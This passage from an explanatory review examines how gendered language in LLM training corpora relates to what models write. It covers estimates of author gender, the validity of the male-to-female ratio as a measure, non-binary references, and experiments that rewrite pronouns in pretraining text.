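| Pages linked from Reddit | 22% | 31% | Reddit users |
| Two collections of books | 16% | 50% | Authors of recently published books |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Wikipedia editors |

Multiplying each share by its weight and adding the results gives 26.5%. Several of the stand-ins are poor. Patent owners often have a lawyer write the application, and people who post links on Reddit usually didn't write the linked pages. The figure for Wikipedia comes from a survey more than a decade old.

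The estimate is weakest for Common Crawl. Kuntz and Silva averaged women's shares for the three kinds of site that stood out among the 25 largest in a filtered version of the crawl. But those 25 sites supplied only about 1% of its text, and nobody knows who wrote the rest. If women wrote 10% of the Common Crawl text, their share of all GPT-3's training text would be 21%, and if they wrote 40%, it would be 39%. Kuntz and Silva expect objections to their methods and admit to "vaguely educated guesses", but they argue that having to guess shows how little companies disclose. The estimate makes it plausible that men wrote most of the training text, but 26.5% is not a reliable figure for women's share.

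Even an exact figure wouldn't predict the male-to-female ratio, which barely differed between male and female authors on Wattpad. In the linguistics examples, women made up 35.5% of the gendered references by female authors (a ratio of 1.8:1) and 31.7% of those by male authors (2.2:1). Replacing every male author with a female one would have removed only part of the surplus of references to men.

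An author's gender may matter more for what a text is about. Kuntz and Silva cite a 2006 study of blogs in which men wrote more about politics, technology and money, and women wrote more about their personal lives.

### People outside the two columns

A male-to-female ratio leaves out people who are neither. Adding a thousand references to non-binary people to a corpus, or deleting all of them, does not change the ratio. If a newspaper wrongly calls a non-binary person "she", the word is counted as a female reference.

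Most of the studies acknowledge that they leave out non-binary people. Derner and colleagues count only masculine and feminine words, and Hansen and colleagues lacked data on how common diseases are among non-binary people. Kotek and colleagues sorted people into men and women because the articles they studied assumed only two genders, and they call this practice harmful to people it doesn't fit. Ju and colleagues searched for "non-binary" before their 37 job nouns, but left it out because they found it only 40 times in Wikipedia and 101 times in 119 billion words from Reddit, which was too little to analyze.

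Some of this scarcity follows from the size of the group. Ju and colleagues cite estimates that between 0.68% and 1% of Americans are non-binary. If references matched population share, a sample with 1,000 references to people would contain seven to ten references to non-binary people. A sample with 55 matches, like one of those from the European Parliament, would contain about half of one, so finding none would not be evidence of underrepresentation. Parity among three groups would instead require a third of all references. The choice between parity and population share therefore matters much more for non-binary people than for men and women, whose shares of the population are nearly equal.

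References to non-binary people are harder to count by pronoun than by the word "non-binary". Many non-binary people use "they", but writers also use it for someone whose gender they don't know ("someone left their coat") or for several people. A program that matches words can't distinguish these three uses. Meta's search of Llama 2's data included "they", but the results don't show how often it referred to one person, let alone to a non-binary one. To find out, a human reader or a language model would have to work out whom each "they" refers to, often from an earlier sentence.

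Counting rarer pronouns produces false matches. Some people use "ze", which is also a Dutch pronoun and a spelling of "the" in a comic French accent. Others use "per", which is also a preposition, as in "miles per hour". In a large corpus, the false matches could easily outnumber the real ones.

Many other references have no gender because the wording doesn't indicate one. In the linguistics examples, 30% of the people were "the students", "everyone" or somebody with a name like Taylor. If authors replaced half of their male characters with "the student", the male-to-female ratio would fall to about 1.1:1, even though the sentences would include no more women than before. The lower ratio wouldn't show whether readers pictured fewer men.

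### Whether the ratio is a valid measure

Social scientists often have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. It distinguishes a construct, the thing one wants to know about, from the measurement that stands in for it.

In one example, some American hospitals used software to choose patients for extra help. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. The proxy seemed sensible because sick people do cost more, but costs also depended on access to care. Black patients had less access, so their costs were lower than those of equally sick white patients. In one system that researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

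Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking a measurement for reliability, which is whether repeating it gives the same result, and for seven aspects of validity. Here is how the male-to-female ratio does as a measure of bias against women:

| Check | Question | The ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does repeating it give the same result? | Yes for a word list and a whole corpus, less so for small samples |
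| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Usually; sports news has more men than celebrity news |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole construct? | No; it omits roles, portrayal and anyone without a gendered word |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Similar word lists often agree, but pronouns and identity terms can disagree |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other things? | No; grammar and the mix of genres also change it |
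| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts? | This takes evidence about model output and about people |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support known hypotheses? | Partly; in American books it fell as women's status rose after 1968, but not before 1945 |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A target of 1:1 rewards any added female word |

The ratio measures almost directly how often a text uses male and female words, much as a ruler measures height. It does much worse on validity checks when it is used to measure bias or harm. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a failed check doesn't make the ratio worthless, but it does show which conclusions need more evidence.

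Grammar and genre affect the ratio much as access to care affected the hospital costs. Agreement between measures can also mislead, because two word lists that both leave out names will miss the same references. When a language model does the counting, as it did with Derner and colleagues' Spanish text, the model needs checking too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine the related use of language models to judge text.

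The last check matters most to anyone who wants to correct a corpus. Jacobs and Wallach describe how American school districts judged teachers by changes in their students' test scores, which encouraged teachers to "teach to the test". Similarly, a developer with a target ratio of 1:1 could meet it by adding thousands of sentences about wives and mothers, which would make the stereotyping worse.

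### Harmful to whom, and why

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behavior they measured. About 16% gave only vague reasons for the research or none, and others gave reasons that didn't fit their methods. Thirty papers cited allocational harms, such as unfair hiring, as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviors are harmful, how, to whom, and why.

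"Language (Technology) is Power" treats representational harms as harmful in their own right, even without proof that somebody lost a job. These harms include language that misrepresents how common different groups are in the population. Comparing a count with a population baseline could help identify that harm. But the paper also asks researchers to give the moral reasoning for calling the language harmful, which a number can't supply.

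Derner and colleagues answer most of these questions. They say that a model that leaves out other genders makes those groups less visible and presents a skewed world as normal. But the harm they describe comes from what a model writes, while the ratio describes the text it was trained on. Their introduction also says that bias in machine learning can do damage in hiring, law enforcement and health care. They later test what models write, but they measure nothing in those three areas. Blodgett and colleagues found the same mismatch in other papers.

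A claim about the newspaper that covers parliament could include a baseline, a harm and the people who suffer it. For example, women are 30% of the members but receive 25% of the references, so readers may underestimate how many women hold office, which is unfair to the women who do and may discourage others from running. This claim could be false, but a researcher could begin to test it by asking the newspaper's readers how many of the members are women.

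## Comparisons of training text with what models write

Most companies keep their training text private, which makes it hard to check whether a model's output follows it. The Allen Institute for AI, however, publishes its OLMo models along with their training text. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used that text in *How far can bias go?* to compare references to men and women in a corpus with those in the output of three models trained on it.

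### Jobs in a corpus and in a model's output

The corpus, Dolma, contains about three trillion tokens, nearly all of them English. For each of 220 occupations, Thaler and colleagues retrieved up to 100,000 documents that mention it. They looked for sentences containing both the occupation and a word from a list of 15 male and 15 female words, such as "he", "wife" and "uncle". They dropped any text with words of both genders or of neither, and calculated the share of the rest that used female words.

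Thaler and colleagues then prompted the OLMo 7B base model and two post-trained versions of it. One version was trained on example answers to instructions, and the other was also trained on preferences between answers. The base model received 23 unfinished sentences for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". The post-trained models received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". Each model produced 50 responses per prompt with each of four methods of picking words. They report more than 16 million responses, although these numbers multiply to only about 3 million.

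Only 28 of the 220 occupations lean female in Dolma, and "homemaker" leans furthest, at 84.8% women. The base model's output closely followed the corpus across occupations, but women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. Post-training raised women's share above its level in the corpus, by 10.5 points after training on example answers and by 27.1 points after training on preferences as well. Women were then the majority in most occupations.

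Thaler and colleagues also calculate how far each set of texts is from an even split. If p is women's share for one occupation and n is the number of occupations, the score is

(1/n) × Σ |p − 0.5|,

where Σ means adding up the distances for all the occupations. The score is 0 if every occupation is half female and 0.5 if each one has a single gender. Because the distance has no sign, an occupation with 25% women and one with 75% women both get 0.25.

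The scores for groups of related jobs can be turned back into women's shares, because Thaler and colleagues also report whether each share rose or fell between corpus and output. The results are approximate:

| Group of jobs | Dolma | Base model | Model trained on answers and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 13% women | 7% | 27% |
| Transportation | 20% | 10% | 44% |
| Management | 20% | 15% | 65% |
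| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 12% | 70% |
| Life and social science | 26% | 22% | 81% |
| Doctors, nurses and similar | 41% | 30% | 81% |
| Cleaning and housekeeping | 52% | 54% | 83% |
| *Average distance score, all jobs* | *0.25* | *0.35* | *0.25* |

The corpus and the last model have the same average score, although about four in five engineers and architects are men in the corpus and seven in ten are women in the model's text. Someone who compared only these two scores would conclude that post-training had brought the model back in line with the corpus. The ranking of jobs by share of women stayed nearly the same, with construction lowest and cleaning highest in every column, so the stereotypes remained even though the overall ratio reversed.

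The base model completed sentences while the other models wrote profiles, so the prompts may explain part of the difference between them. But within each model, the choice of prompt and the method of picking words explained less than 3% of the variation in gender, so prompt wording is unlikely to account for most of the roughly 36-point difference.

The smaller gap between the corpus and the base model is less certain. The list of occupations includes "model", "driver" and "conductor", which often don't refer to people. Thaler and colleagues also seem to have counted sentences in the corpus but whole responses from the models, and a longer text is more likely to mention both genders, which excludes it from the count.

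The close match between Dolma and the base model is good evidence that a model picks up which gender a corpus links with which job. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the overall male-to-female ratio. The match covers 220 occupations, but one corpus and one base model give only one pair of overall ratios to compare. Adding a million reports on men's football that mention no occupation would raise the ratio in Dolma without changing any of the 220 figures. We can't tell from this study whether a model trained on the enlarged corpus would write about fewer female engineers.

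### What post-training changes

The share of references to women also rose during the post-training of a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested the model before post-training and after each of three stages. The first stage used example answers and the second used preferences, as for the older model. The third used tasks whose answers a program can check.

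The researchers asked for 19,200 short life stories about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree. Half of the prompts stated the person's gender, and the other half told the model to fill in missing details, "for example: name, gender, ethnicity". A different language model then labeled each story's subject as male, female or neither. The label matched the stated gender in 90.5% of the stories whose prompts gave one. Counting pronouns would have worked less well, because about 16% of those stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

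When the prompt left the gender open, the odds of a female subject, meaning the number of women for each man, were higher after every stage than in the base model. The last column shows what this would mean for a job in which the base model made half of the people women:

| After training on | Odds compared with the base model | 95% interval | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
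| Preferences | 2.77 times | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 times | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

The increase over the base model is clear, and most of it came with the first stage. The second and third stages may have added little, since the intervals overlap heavily. Occupation mattered far more than training stage. The odds of a woman were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter.

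Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause in the text used for the first stage of training, about 2.1 million instructions with their responses. It contains 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, a male-to-female ratio of 0.93:1. Few of the large collections that researchers have counted contain more female words than male ones, but the difference here is small. A model that copied this ratio exactly would make 52% of its characters women. Some of the extra female words may not refer to women, since the word list includes "miss", which is also a verb.

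When the same text mentions a job, it usually presents the worker as a man. If the model had followed those mentions, post-training should have reduced the share of women instead of raising it. However, Gadhia and colleagues labeled the gender of workers only in the users' messages, whereas a model at this stage normally learns to write the responses, which may well mention more women. The researchers also didn't count words in the preference data, so the text could still explain the increase.

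They didn't count the pretraining text either. Even before post-training, OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to the American workforce in nearly all of 84 occupations, while the older OLMo base model did the opposite. The two models learned from different text, but the prompts also differed. A model prompted for a name and a gender has to choose a gender, while a model can continue "On a typical day, the plumber" without choosing one. Without a count of the newer corpus, nobody can say how much of the change came from the text.

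Women's share also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks each word. Lower temperatures favor the most likely words and so exaggerate any lead one gender has. OLMo 3 wrote about women more often at lower temperatures.

In the stories where the prompt stated the gender, the numbers of men and women were equal by design, but post-training still changed men's and women's stories differently. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content varied from one story to the next. In the base model, women's stories varied slightly more than men's. Post-training made men's stories much more varied but women's only a little, so women's stories ended up about half a standard deviation less varied than men's. The tone became less positive for both, but the drop was smaller for women. When the model chose the gender, most of these differences disappeared.

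### When output doesn't follow word frequencies

A model's output can differ from the frequencies in its training text because the input gives it better information. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied programs that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. The English words "I have become a student" don't show the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation needs "diventato" for a man or "diventata" for a woman.

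These programs had learned from a single public dataset, so Conti and colleagues could count how often each form occurred in it. For the words they tested, the masculine form made up about 70% of uses on average. When the main program they studied produced a feminine form, that form was the rarer one in the training text 86% to 92% of the time, depending on the language. Picking the more common form of each word therefore can't explain most of the program's feminine forms.

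Many of the speakers were women, so a correct translation often had to use the feminine form, even though it is the rarer one for most words. The program could detect a speaker's likely gender from the sound of words such as "I". It still got only 77% to 81% of feminine forms right, compared with 91% to 94% of masculine ones.

Removing the audio shows what the program had learned from text alone. Its average preference for masculine forms was then 74% to 81%, compared with 68% to 71% in the training data. A second program design, trained on the same dataset, had a preference of 63% to 64%, which is weaker than in the training data.

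In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) made a more closely matched comparison by training pairs of same-sized models on identical text. One model in each pair was a decoder, which predicts the next word from the words before it, as chatbots do. The other was an encoder, which fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides. They then tested which pronoun each model favored in sentences about workers. The stereotypical worker was a man in half of the sentences and a woman in the other half.

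Both encoders and decoders favored male pronouns, but encoders chose neutral ones such as "they" much more often than decoders did. Larger decoders also used male pronouns less than smaller ones. The ratio in the training text can't explain either difference, because all the models were trained on the same text. The test may partly explain the difference between encoders and decoders, since encoders filled a blank while decoders compared whole sentences.

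A third result seems at first to show that models' gender preferences don't depend on their training text. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, tested 28 models on sentences without words strongly associated with either gender. One pair was "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They counted a model as preferring one version if it gave that version at least 1.65 times the probability of the other. Across their tests, models had no preference in only 9% to 41% of sentences. For the example above, 22 of the 28 models preferred "he".

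To find words that don't lean toward a gender, Belem and colleagues used the Pile, a large public training corpus. They scored each word by how often it appears near "she" and near "he", corrected for how common those pronouns are overall. The score is equivalent to

log [(uses near "she" ÷ uses near "he") ÷ (all uses of "she" ÷ all uses of "he")].

A word with a score of 0 has no special link with either gender. Belem and colleagues expected a model that had learned the corpus to give "he" and "she" equal probability in sentences made of such words. But the formula removes the overall surplus of "he", and there is no reason to expect the model to remove it too. In a corpus with two uses of "he" for each "she", a word that appears 2,000 times near "he" and 1,000 times near "she" scores exactly 0. A model that had learned those frequencies should still give "he" about twice the probability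 of "she".

A high male-to-female ratio would therefore predict a preference for "he" in these sentences, but the models didn't show one consistently. In two older tests' sentences about workers, all of them preferred "he" more often than "she", even after the researchers removed sentences with strongly gendered words. On new sentences that ChatGPT wrote for the study, several preferred "she" more often. For Pythia 12B, a model trained on the Pile, male preferences outnumbered female ones by 55 percentage points on one of the older tests, while female preferences led by 21 points on the shortest new sentences. A corpus's single overall ratio can't explain opposite preferences in the same model.

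### Whether models write mostly about men or women

Studies of longer texts disagree just as sharply. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that women made up between 65% and more than 80% of the main characters in stories written by ten recent models. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) found that 61% of gendered words and names in children's stories were male. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, September 2026) put men at 66% in scripts and other media.

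| | Stories about workers | Children's stories | Scripts and other media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A story opening about someone in a given job, with a full name | A simple story, often with a given character trait | A film, podcast or other item about an Indian, Kenyan, Nigerian or American doing a job or chore |
| Languages | English | English | English, Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba |
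| What counts | The main character, judged by name | Every gendered word and name | The main character, judged by the whole text |
| Result | 65% to over 80% female | 61% male | 66% male |

The first two studies both tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so a difference in models can't explain why their results conflict. Both models wrote mostly about women when Chen and colleagues asked them to write about a worker. When Masoudian and colleagues asked for a simple story without specifying a trait, male words and names made up about 72% of the total for GPT-4o and 73% for GPT-4o mini. The 61% figure is an average across five models for stories whose prompts added one trait or type of ending.

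The two measures could give different results even for the same stories. Suppose there are ten stories, seven with a woman as the main character and three with a man. Each of the women's stories has six female words and six male ones, because the main character talks to her brother and her male boss. Each of the men's stories has twelve male words and two female ones. Women are 70% of the main characters, but the average male share of gendered words is 61%. Nobody has applied both measures to one set of stories, so the size of this effect is unknown.

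The prompts probably matter too. Chen and colleagues' prompt requires a full name, so the model has to choose a person, usually one with a recognizable gender. The prompts for children's stories mention no job, but some include a character trait. For all five models, traits stereotyped as masculine produced a larger male share than prompts with no trait. A single trait stereotyped as feminine, such as caring, produced a smaller male share for four of the five. The exception was the model whose stories were rated lowest for quality.

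Chen and colleagues ranked 106 occupations by the share of men in the models' stories, then compared this ranking with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems and with American labor statistics. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to the ratings than to the statistics. The stories overstated women's share of many jobs but still followed common beliefs about which jobs are the most male.

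Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the surplus of women. They cite GPT-2 XL, an older model without modern post-training, which made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. The two OLMo studies are better evidence because they follow the same model through its training. Their results support a large effect of post-training, but the newer OLMo base model already had a high share of women, which suggests that post-training isn't the only cause.

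Kazemi and colleagues' results depend heavily on language. They surveyed 695 people in the four countries about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same questions directly, and separately asked them to create media about someone doing each task. Among the five models not adapted to a particular country, men averaged 44% in the direct answers and 66% in the generated media. For cooks, the share of men rose from 16% in the direct answers to 79% in the media. The 44% is approximate because the researchers had to convert phrases such as "most often done by men" into percentages.

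This shift toward men was large in Hindi and Yoruba, smaller but clear in Swahili, and absent in Hausa. When the prompts were in English, it was small and not statistically significant for the three countries outside the United States. Grammar alone doesn't explain the pattern. Hindi and Hausa both have grammatical gender, but Hindi had the shift and Hausa didn't. Yoruba and Swahili also had it, although neither has separate words for "he" and "she".

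Kazemi and colleagues say their results conflict with Chen and colleagues' because of the roles, nationalities and languages in the prompts, and because the studies identified gender in different ways. Language is the most convincing explanation, since Kazemi and colleagues' own data show how much it matters. Judging gender by name is less likely to have caused a large error, because the method was right 98.8% of the time when Chen and colleagues checked 3,000 of their stories by hand.

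Instructions can also change the ratio while the training text stays the same. When Kazemi and colleagues added a request for "diverse and balanced representation across genders", seven of the eight models shifted too far toward women. The correlation between GPT-5.1's choices and the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. A request to match the country's real demographics avoided the overcorrection but did not bring the models closer to the survey.

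The share of men in the generated media approaches the roughly 75% that earlier studies found in film and television. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reflect media in their training text. That is plausible, but they didn't count men and women in any training corpus, and their interpretation doesn't explain why the same models behave differently in English.

One of the models gives a more direct hint that training text matters. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was trained on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, and it was the only one of the eight to shift toward women when it generated media. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same underlying design, shifted strongly toward men. The two also differ in language and country, so isolating the effect of the training text would take an experiment that changes only that text.

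## Experiments that change the gendered words in training text

To find out whether the gendered words in a training text affect what a model writes, researchers have to change the words, train a model on the result and compare it with a model trained on the original. Existing corpora with different male-to-female ratios also differ in other ways, so comparing them isn't enough. For example, a corpus with few women may contain a lot of sports news, and a model trained on it may write mostly about men because it writes mostly about football. The close match between Dolma and the OLMo base model is also only a correlation.

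Chance also affects training. The most careful experiments start from a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, and continue training from it twice, using the same text in the same order except for the altered words. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found that even two runs on identical text gave different results, which they attribute to the way training divides the work among many processors. They therefore repeat each run several times and compare the averages. They count a feature of the text as a cause of a behavior if changing the feature measurably changes the behavior, even if the behavior has other causes.

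### Stories about men only, women only or both

Derner and colleagues tested the effect of the ratio through continual pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new text. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o for very long stories, some exclusively about men and others exclusively about women. They collected 5,000 sentences of each kind in Spanish, Valencian and English. At 40 to 50 sentences per story, each set of 5,000 came from little more than 100 stories. A third set for each language alternated sentences from the two kinds of story. The male-to-female ratios of the three sets were around 100:1, 1:100 and 1:1.

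They then trained three small models on each set for fewer than 20 steps, where each step adjusts the model once based on a batch of text. Afterward, each model continued ten openings, such as "A story in a hair salon tells that" and "A story at a senior management meeting tells that". The stories were about 100 tokens long, and they repeated all ten openings five times. They counted the results with the BOLD word list in English and with gpt-4-turbo in the other languages.

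| Language and model | Before | After male-only text | After mixed text | After female-only text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.38:1 | 3.89:1 | 2.08:1 | 1.14:1 |
| Spanish, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.81:1 | 3.77:1 | 1.90:1 | 1.14:1 |
| Spanish, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.03:1 | 4.65:1 | 1.95:1 | 1.06:1 |
| Valencian, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.21:1 | 6.63:1 | 2.82:1 | 0.98:1 |
| Valencian, Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.47:1 | 4.52:1 | 2.06:1 | 1.09:1 |
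| Valencian, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.77:1 | 5.90:1 | 2.04:1 | 1.10:1 |
| English, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.98:1 | 2.31:1 | 1.70:1 | 1.00:1 |
| English, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.49:1 | 1.74:1 | 1.32:1 | 1.12:1 |
| English, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.73:1 | 1.90:1 | 1.61:1 | 1.01:1 |
| *Average male share* | *72%* | *77%* | *65%* | *52%* |

In all nine rows, male-only text raised the ratio, mixed text lowered it, and female-only text brought it close to parity. The largest rise more than doubled the ratio, from 3.21:1 to 6.63:1, but increased the male share by only 11 percentage points, from 76% to 87%. Female-only text lowered the same model's male share by 27 points.

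Female-only text brought the output closer to parity than mixed text did because training moved the output only part of the way toward each training set's male share. On average, the models began at 72% male, and the three training sets were about 99%, 50% and 1% male. The output moved 19% of the way toward the male-only text, 30% of the way toward the mixed text and 29% of the way toward the female-only text. Moving 29% of the way from 72% to 1% happens to give a share close to 50%. With more training, the female-only text would probably have produced stories mostly about women, while the mixed text would have brought the output closer to parity.

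Derner and colleagues stopped training early because much longer training made the stories more alike, a sign that the models were starting to repeat the training text. So the near-parity in the last column depends on the length of training as well as on the text.

### What this experiment leaves open

Real corpora don't have male-to-female ratios near 100:1. Switching from male-only to mixed text lowered the male share of the training text by about 49 points and the male share of the output by 12. If the effect is proportional, changing the ratio in the training text from 4:1 to 1:1, which lowers the male share by 30 points, would lower the male share of the output by about 7 points. This estimate is rough and applies to a very short period of training.

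The training sets also differed in more than their gendered words. gpt-4o may write about soldiers or sailors when asked for a story without women, and may choose a different setting when asked for one without men. The mixed set may also be incoherent, because the researchers' description suggests that they alternated single sentences from unrelated stories, one about a man and the next about a woman. Swapping the genders in one set of stories would have avoided both problems.

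Each ratio comes from fifty short stories, or about 5,000 tokens. In English, the increase after male-only text was less than twice its standard error for every model, though all nine rows rose, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The five repetitions cover only the story writing. Derner and colleagues seem to have trained each version once, so their standard deviations leave out the variation between training runs that Nadkarni and colleagues observed.

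The outcome was another count of gendered words. The experiment is good evidence that changing the count in a training text can change the count in the output, but it doesn't show what the additional women were doing. Derner and colleagues report one ratio for all ten openings, which ranged from stereotypically male settings to stereotypically female ones. A separate ratio for each opening would have helped, because if female-only text added women to the hair salon but not to the management meeting, the overall ratio would improve while the stereotype got stronger.

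About a hundred stories at the end of training nearly erased a surplus of men that the models had picked up from an enormous amount of earlier text. Post-training uses far more text than those stories and could easily do the same. The ratio in the pretraining corpus would then be a poor predictor of the finished assistant's output.

### Changing totals and changing co-occurrence

An edit to a corpus can change the overall ratio, the co-occurrence of gendered words with particular jobs, or both. Take an invented corpus of 500 sentences with one pronoun each. A hundred are about engineers (80 "he", 20 "she"), a hundred are about nurses (10 "he", 90 "she"), and the other 300 mention no job (210 "he", 90 "she"). Here is what several edits would do:

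| Edit | Male-to-female ratio | "She" for engineers | "She" for nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5:1 | 20% | 90% |
| Add 100 sentences with "she" and no job | 1:1 | 20% | 90% |
| Change 35 engineers to "she" and 35 nurses to "he" | 1.5:1 | 55% | 55% |
| Change every "he" to "she" | 0:1 | 100% | 100% |
| Change "he" to "she" for engineers only | 0.8:1 | 100% | 90% |
| Change "she" to "he" for nurses only | 3.5:1 | 20% | 0% |
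| Add a copy of every sentence with the gender swapped | 1:1 | 50% | 50% |

The first edit equalizes the number of male and female references but keeps the stereotype, while the second removes the stereotype without changing the ratio. The other edits change both, as do most published experiments. For example, Derner and colleagues' female-only stories added female references to the corpus and also gave every job in those stories to a woman.

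### Replacing "he" with "she" late in pretraining

The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), used four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. All four are small by current standards. The researchers went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of pretraining, replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining 7% of the text with feminine ones, and trained the models to the end again. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this with the last 21%. Everything else about the text, including its order, stayed the same.

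One of their tests was WinoBias, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published in 2018. Its sentences mention two professions and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The task is to work out which person the pronoun refers to. In half of the sentences the pronoun matches the gender stereotype for that person's job, and in the other half it goes against the stereotype.

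Biderman and colleagues adapted the test so that the model chose between pronouns, and scored how often it preferred the stereotypical one. The score fell for every model size, and the largest model went from preferring stereotypical pronouns to preferring anti-stereotypical ones. The models' ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

This result is harder to interpret than it looks, because a model can get a lower score just by choosing "she" almost everywhere. Let m be the share of sentences about mostly male jobs in which the model prefers "she", and f the share for mostly female jobs. If there are equally many of each, the score is

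½ × [(1 − m) + f].

A model that prefers "she" for 30% of the mostly male jobs and 70% of the mostly female ones scores 70%. If the swap raises those shares to 94% and 98%, the score falls to 52%. The model then looks almost unbiased, although it prefers "she" for nearly every job.

A general push toward "she" can't easily explain the largest model's result, though. A score below 50% requires m to be larger than f, so the model must prefer "she" more often for carpenters than for nurses. This may be because the text about mostly male jobs contained more "he" to replace, which gave the model more new examples of women.

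Biderman and colleagues also used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. A model without a preference would favor the stereotypical sentence in 50% of pairs. The swap reduced the models' preference for stereotypes, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The scores fluctuated a lot during training, and they couldn't tell whether the models were changing or the test was unreliable.

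### Rewriting pronouns near particular jobs

Nadkarni and colleagues changed pronouns only in documents that mention certain professions. They tested two OLMo 2 models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences. The sentences in a pair differ only in the gender of the pronoun. Each model had to name the profession that the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences.

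They went through the experiment in four steps:

1. find the pairs in which a model, at a chosen checkpoint, gets the stereotypical sentence right and the other one wrong;
2. find documents that mention the professions in question in the batch of training text the model read just before that checkpoint;
3. change every stereotypical pronoun in those documents to the opposite gender;
4. go back to the checkpoint before that batch, train the model on the edited version and test it on the same pairs again.

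Some errors in the chosen pairs would disappear by chance on a second try, so the researchers compared the results with models retrained on the unedited batch. They ran each version three times.

| Edit | Model | Test pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" to "she" near mostly male jobs | 1B | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| "He" to "she" near mostly male jobs | 7B | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
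| "She" to "he" near mostly female jobs | 1B | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| "She" to "he" near mostly female jobs | 7B | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The gap in accuracy shrank in all four cases. The smaller model started with a larger gap, which also shrank more. Nadkarni and colleagues show the reductions in a bar chart but don't state their sizes. The smallest test has only 18 pairs, so a single pair accounts for more than five percentage points.

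In this experiment, changing "he" to "she" lowers the overall male-to-female ratio and changing "she" to "he" raises it, yet each edit reduced the stereotype it targeted. If a high ratio were the only cause of stereotyping, adding more "he" should have increased stereotyping. Both edits weakened the link between a job and its usual pronoun.

The test's format supports this reading. The sentence already contains the pronoun, and the model chooses between two professions, so a general tendency to predict "she" doesn't favor either answer. The adapted test in the Pythia experiment doesn't control for that tendency.

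The researchers changed every matching pronoun in a document, even if it referred to somebody other than the worker. They also edited only 150 to 500 steps near the beginning of pretraining and tested the models right afterward, so the effect might fade by the end of pretraining. The link between a job and a pronoun in one batch is probably only part of the cause. In a parallel experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models got fewer of those facts right, but they still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than a method that always gives the most common answer, and they could have learned the remaining facts from earlier batches.

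A newer experiment balances the pronouns instead of reversing them. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, continued the pretraining of BERT and several related models, which fill in hidden words. They made their training text by counterfactual data augmentation, which creates gender-swapped versions of sentences. They then measured the probabilities the models assigned to male and female words in sentences about professions. BERT-base's bias score, where 0 is best, fell from 1.27 to 0.08 for "he" and "she" and from 2.51 to 0.36 for "his" and "her".

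These are large reductions, and Hossain and colleagues report that the models did as well as before on other language tasks. But the training text had both its totals and its job links balanced, like the last edit in the invented corpus, so we can't tell from the result which change mattered. The score also measures almost exactly what the training was meant to change, so a model could do well on it and still write different kinds of stories about men and women.

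### Taking gender out of the text

Another approach is to replace gendered words with neutral ones. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, searched 200 million tokens of web text for words such as "spokesman" and "showgirl" and listed neutral replacements. "Spokesman" appeared 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times, while "businessman" was more than 16 times as common as "businesswoman". They used the list to rewrite 514,000 tokens of news, web pages and Wikipedia. In a second version, they also replaced "he" and "she" with singular "they".

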